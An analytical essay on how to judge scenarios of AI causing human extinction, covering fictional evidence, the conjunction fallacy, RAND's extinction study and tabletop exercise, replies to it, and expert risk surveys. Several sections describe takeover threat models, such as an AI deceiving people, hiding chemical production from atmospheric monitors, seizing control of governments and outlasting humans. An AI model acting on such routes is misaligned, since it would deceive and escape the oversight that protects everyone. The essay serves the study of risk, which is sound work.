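In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that when advanced AI comes up, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He argues that they reason as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here too, even though they don't believe the films are prophecies. He once caught himself doing this when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces.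 Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

Fiction also can't express uncertainty, because an author who doesn't know what weapon the hero will carry still has to choose one. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A story contains hundreds of such choices, and referring to it by a title like *The Matrix* makes them seem like one idea.

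He measures the evidence needed in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Picking out one future from 2^100 takes 100 bits. After the first 98, only four possibilities remain, so nearly all the evidence goes into reaching that short list. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. Someone who asks "could we beat the robots?" similarly assumes there would be robots, and factories to supply them.

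### The effect of detail

Adding detail to a prediction can only make it less likely, or at best leave its probability unchanged. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A),

and the second factor can't be more than 1. People's estimates often go the other way. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the first prediction would come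 true in every case where the second did.

An AI takeover story has many steps. If it has ten, and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step believable may come away thinking the story is almost certain.

This counts much more against the particular story than against its ending. If 100 mutually exclusive stories each had a 0.2% chance and all ended with machines in control, that ending would have a 20% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an argument like this when they claim to know the ending without knowing the path. It works only if there are many paths and they don't all depend on the same doubtful step. Nearly every story of machines outliving people requires the machines to be self-sufficient, so if that turned out to be impossible, most of the 100 could not happen.

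### What a written scenario is good for

The analysts' mistake also shows how detail can help. Many of those who saw only the shorter prediction probably couldn't think of a reason for relations to break down, so their estimates may have been too low. The longer prediction supplied a reason, the invasion. The philosopher Huw Price has defended science fiction on similar grounds, as a way of understanding the range of possible futures.

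Writing out a scenario can also expose a missing step. A writer can claim that "AI kills everyone and takes over" without mentioning electricity, but one who describes the following month has to say who or what runs the power stations, or leave a gap that readers can find. AI 2027 gives a figure for robot production, which readers can compare with what factories make now. Čapek had never seen an electronic computer, but he found the central difficulty by asking what his robots would do when they began to wear out.

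Yudkowsky rejects the defence that science fiction writers have already done some of the thinking for us, because storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. His objection is strong against treating a plot as evidence of what will happen, but weaker against using it as a list of things to check. The reader still has to check them, because a writer can fill any gap by invention, as when a single line of dialogue gives Skynet its automated factories.

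## How risk analysts judge such scenarios

Risk analysts also write out scenarios to find the missing steps. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon did this for RAND in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study behind Vermeer's figure of 800,000 survivors.

### RAND's three cases

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One good counterexample would refute this, and Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team looked for one in nuclear war, disease and climate change. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons but could not rule out extinction by pathogens.

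The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable, but adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it. An AI system would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide its purpose and effects from the people who monitor the atmosphere.

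An attack that warmed the climate might leave AI hardware running longer than a pandemic would. Warming doesn't damage chips directly, and the people who maintain them could keep working until the heat became unbearable. But data centres would get harder to cool, and the workers would eventually die too.

Vermeer calls all these scenarios "immensely challenging" to carry out and says that none could happen by accident. The team found that an AI system would need to meet four conditions:

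1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough.
4. It can survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

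The RAND report adds that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. If one attack left 1% of people alive and a second left 1% of those, about 820,000 would survive, as many as after a single disease that killed 99.99%. This estimate assumes that survivors of the first attack are no harder to reach than anyone else, but many would have survived because they lived somewhere remote. If the second attack used nuclear weapons, it could also destroy power lines and factories that the AI system needed.

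The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because even a scenario with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive. The study is good evidence about physical limits, such as how much of the planet existing nuclear weapons could contaminate. It is much weaker evidence that the total risk is small, because the team examined only three routes.

Vermeer argues against halting AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would prefer to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict heat-trapping gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. Most of these measures would improve humanity's chances in a disaster, whatever its cause. But his case against stopping depends on a judgement about what people value, which analysing the three scenarios can't settle.

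### If the machine is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that RAND analysed the wrong event. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough force to end resistance, which takes far fewer deaths. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and "over any timespan". A comment below the post adds that there would be "no hurry", since the system might have billions of years.

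This seriously challenges RAND's reasoning, which relies on people having time to respond. Communities would isolate themselves from a pandemic, for instance, and inspectors might notice the production of dangerous gases. But if an AI system already controlled governments, communications and weapons, it could use that time to stop people from responding.

The Dutch example also shows that control requires people or capable robots in the country. The Germans had an army there, and Dutch workers kept the trains and power stations running under the occupation. When the railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains. An AI system without capable robots would have had no staff of its own to replace the strikers.

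Whether an AI system could safely wait depends on how secure its control was. If it had a 1% chance each year of losing control through sabotage, a revolt or a rival system, it would have a 90% chance of keeping control for ten years, 61% for fifty years and less than 1% for five hundred. Waiting "billions of years" would therefore require almost perfect control. But the system would only have to keep control until it became self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this would more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee thinks it would probably take about fifty.

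The reply therefore makes RAND's fourth condition less of an obstacle but does not remove it, because a system already in control could have people build the machines that would replace them. The weak point of the argument is still how the system would take control. The reply suggests that the system could manipulate people through the media or hire them with stolen money, but calls all this speculative. One commenter asked for a concrete example, and defended RAND for deliberately limiting its study to methods that might kill everyone.

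The Observatory also criticises RAND for assuming that a far more intelligent system would keep to three methods that people had already thought of. It finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article. The report considers it a serious danger that an AI system might gain unauthorised control of nuclear weapons or deceive the people who can order a strike, even though it doesn't expect either to cause extinction.

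### Multiplying the conditions

It is tempting to estimate a probability for each of RAND's four conditions and multiply them. If each has a 30% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081,

or less than 1%.

But the conditions are probably not independent. A system that could run chemical plants without human help would probably also be good at planning, hiding its actions and persuading people. Suppose the first condition has a 30% chance, and each of the others has a 70% chance if the ones before it hold. The result is then

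0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.103,

or about 10%, which is nearly 13 times as high.

If we know only that each condition has a 30% chance, the chance of all four could be anything from zero to 30%. It would be 30% if the conditions always occurred together, and zero if they never all did. Where it falls in that range depends on how the conditions are related. The three that concern ability are probably the most closely linked. The fourth, that a system has the objective of killing everyone, doesn't follow from greater ability alone.

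A well-known estimate by Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, shows how multiplying probabilities can mislead. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won. One unlikely success doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who gets through the first four stages has shown strengths that should help him in the last two. Similarly, someone judging whether an AI system could run a power grid without people should imagine a system that has already deceived its developers and seized factories, rather than the average AI system of today.

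### Many routes to the same end

An outcome is more likely when there are more ways to reach it. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala argues that AI could become dangerous in many ways, so preventing one would still leave the others possible. A system might escape from its developers, or they might gradually give it more freedom because it is useful. It might become capable of great harm through one narrow skill or through general intelligence, and it might act alone or alongside other systems.

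If *n* independent routes each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses the 0.81% chance calculated above for each route. It compares fully independent routes with routes that all require self-sufficient AI, which I assume has a 30% chance of existing.

| Number of routes | All independent | All require self-sufficient AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
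| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

The shared requirement barely lowers the total probability when there are ten routes but halves it when there are a hundred, and the total can't exceed 30% however many routes there are. Sotala's argument therefore works best for disasters that AI could cause without having to outlast people.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger make a different argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They point out that people can survive in only a small fraction of the physical conditions that might exist on Earth. If an AI could transform the planet at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and people could not stop it, they argue that it would probably make Earth unlivable for people unless its developers had taken great care to make it safe. This could happen even if the AI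 was not trying to kill anyone.

Machines tolerate some conditions that people can't. Microsoft's underwater servers, for example, failed less often in dry nitrogen, in which a person would suffocate. On Critch and Krueger's argument, an AI system would not need the objective of causing extinction, which is RAND's first condition. This doesn't contradict Vermeer's claim that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, because Critch and Krueger have in mind a transformation of the whole planet rather than a single attack. But people might still be able to stop a system that needed them to run its power stations, so the argument applies mainly to AI that no longer depends on people.

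Analysts can also count the ways humanity might survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if technical barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful, if a ban does so, if AI's goals lead it to spare people, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these four protections had a 50% chance of working when the others had failed, the chance of destruction would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each had only a 10% chance, the chance of destruction would be 0.9^4, or about 66%.

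An analyst who lists what an attacker needs will tend to get a low probability for the scenario, while one who lists what could save humanity can easily get a high one. Neither list is wrong, but an analyst can make almost any conclusion look cautious by listing enough small probabilities.

### Tracing how protections fail

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this problem by giving no probabilities. They call their paper a failure-mode analysis, after a method engineers use to find weaknesses in machines. Engineers go through a machine part by part, ask how each part could fail and what would happen next, and score each failure for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection. Sienicki and Sienicki ask the same questions but don't score the failures.

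Risk analysts trace a catastrophe through a series of steps. A hazardous process involving AI has effects in the real world, the harm spreads, and people fail to stop it. The damage then affects a whole civilisation, attempts to preserve or restore society fail, and the result becomes permanent. The steps can overlap, and each needs its own evidence. They can also conflict, because as the harm spreads, fewer people are left to maintain any AI system needed for the later steps.

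Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying one standard set of factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, because different dangers depend on different factors. RAND's four conditions, for instance, describe an autonomous attack. Misuse doesn't require the first or the fourth, so multiplying all four would make misuse look far less likely than it is.

They also describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. They write it as

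G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

but accept that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate the gap. It could also mislead. A gap that is growing may still leave a safe margin, and one that stays the same may already be dangerous.

This method helps analysts find unsupported steps and choose safeguards. If every version of a scenario depends on one step, preventing that step blocks them all. But a government can't use the method to decide which of two dangers deserves more money, because that depends partly on how likely each one is.

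### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might respond to an AI attack. Smith and colleagues describe four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. Seventeen current or former American government officials and 33 analysts played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

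The participants first learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

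In all four runs, the participants' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. If they thought it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to stop China from taking advantage of it elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they thought it was terrorists, they might want China in a coalition against them. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation, so the participants looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

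Participants in every run wanted to shut down the affected machines, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could turn them off selectively. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the robots come from abroad. Shutting down everything could cut off services people need to survive. People and an attacking AI both rely on infrastructure that each might want to deny to the other.

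They also lacked a way to fight back. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using EMP weapons, which could damage the power grid they were trying to save. They wanted communications that the AI could not compromise, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a channel to China set up in advance. Some thought the public should destroy dangerous machines, but others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Above all, they wanted a plan, which they said the United States did not have.

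The exercise is some evidence against relying on people having time to respond. The participants had a week in the scenario, but they spent much of their discussion on who had attacked them, and they lacked the tools to act even once they knew. However, RAND's designers decided in advance that the agents would spread, that investigators would need a week to identify them, and that the government would have roughly its present capabilities. The participants also had only two hours to devise a response that real officials would work on day and night.

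### What people disagree about

People who study the same scenarios reach very different conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used large language models to break down the arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers. They sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values.

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When optimistic conclusions were paired with pessimistic ones from different guests, 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on AI's effect on human relationships. The guests' arguments about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy,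 a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

The debate over whether machines need people to maintain them fits this pattern. Everyone agrees that power stations need operators now. People disagree about whether robots will run them by 2040, which is a forecast, and whether an AI system would spare people it depends on, which is a claim about cause and effect.

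The method can show which claims a debate depends on, but not who is right. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. For 76% of the conclusions, the language models had to fill in at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts on both sides worked together for months but their views converged little, although we might expect discussion to reduce a disagreement about forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the project in 2023. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

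### Forecasts of catastrophe

There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing everyone, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. People in the field nevertheless exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and his wording could cover both.

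Larger surveys include more precise questions. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. Both the survey and the tournament are old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

| Who | What AI would cause | Median estimate |
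| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people could not control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% |

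The two estimates from the 2023 survey can't both be right. A catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result looks like the error Tversky and Kahneman found, where adding a cause to the description of an event makes it seem more probable.

The 2022 figures also allow a rough estimate of how likely the forecasters thought extinction would be if a catastrophe happened. The estimate is 25% for the AI experts (3% divided by 12%) and 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% divided by 2.13%). It is rough because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the individual answers. The two groups differed nearly sixfold on the chance of a catastrophe, but much less on whether it would end in extinction.

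Both ratios seem high for an attack with today's technology, since RAND found it hard to describe one that leaves no survivors. They make more sense if the forecasters were imagining the AI of 2080, which might have robots to run its power stations. The forecasters may also have thought much less about how survivors would live than about how an attack might start.

We can't check these forecasts against past extinctions, but we can check shorter-term predictions from the same tournament. The AI experts and other specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress. But we can infer little from this error about their extinction forecasts, because solving olympiad problems doesn't require robots or power stations.
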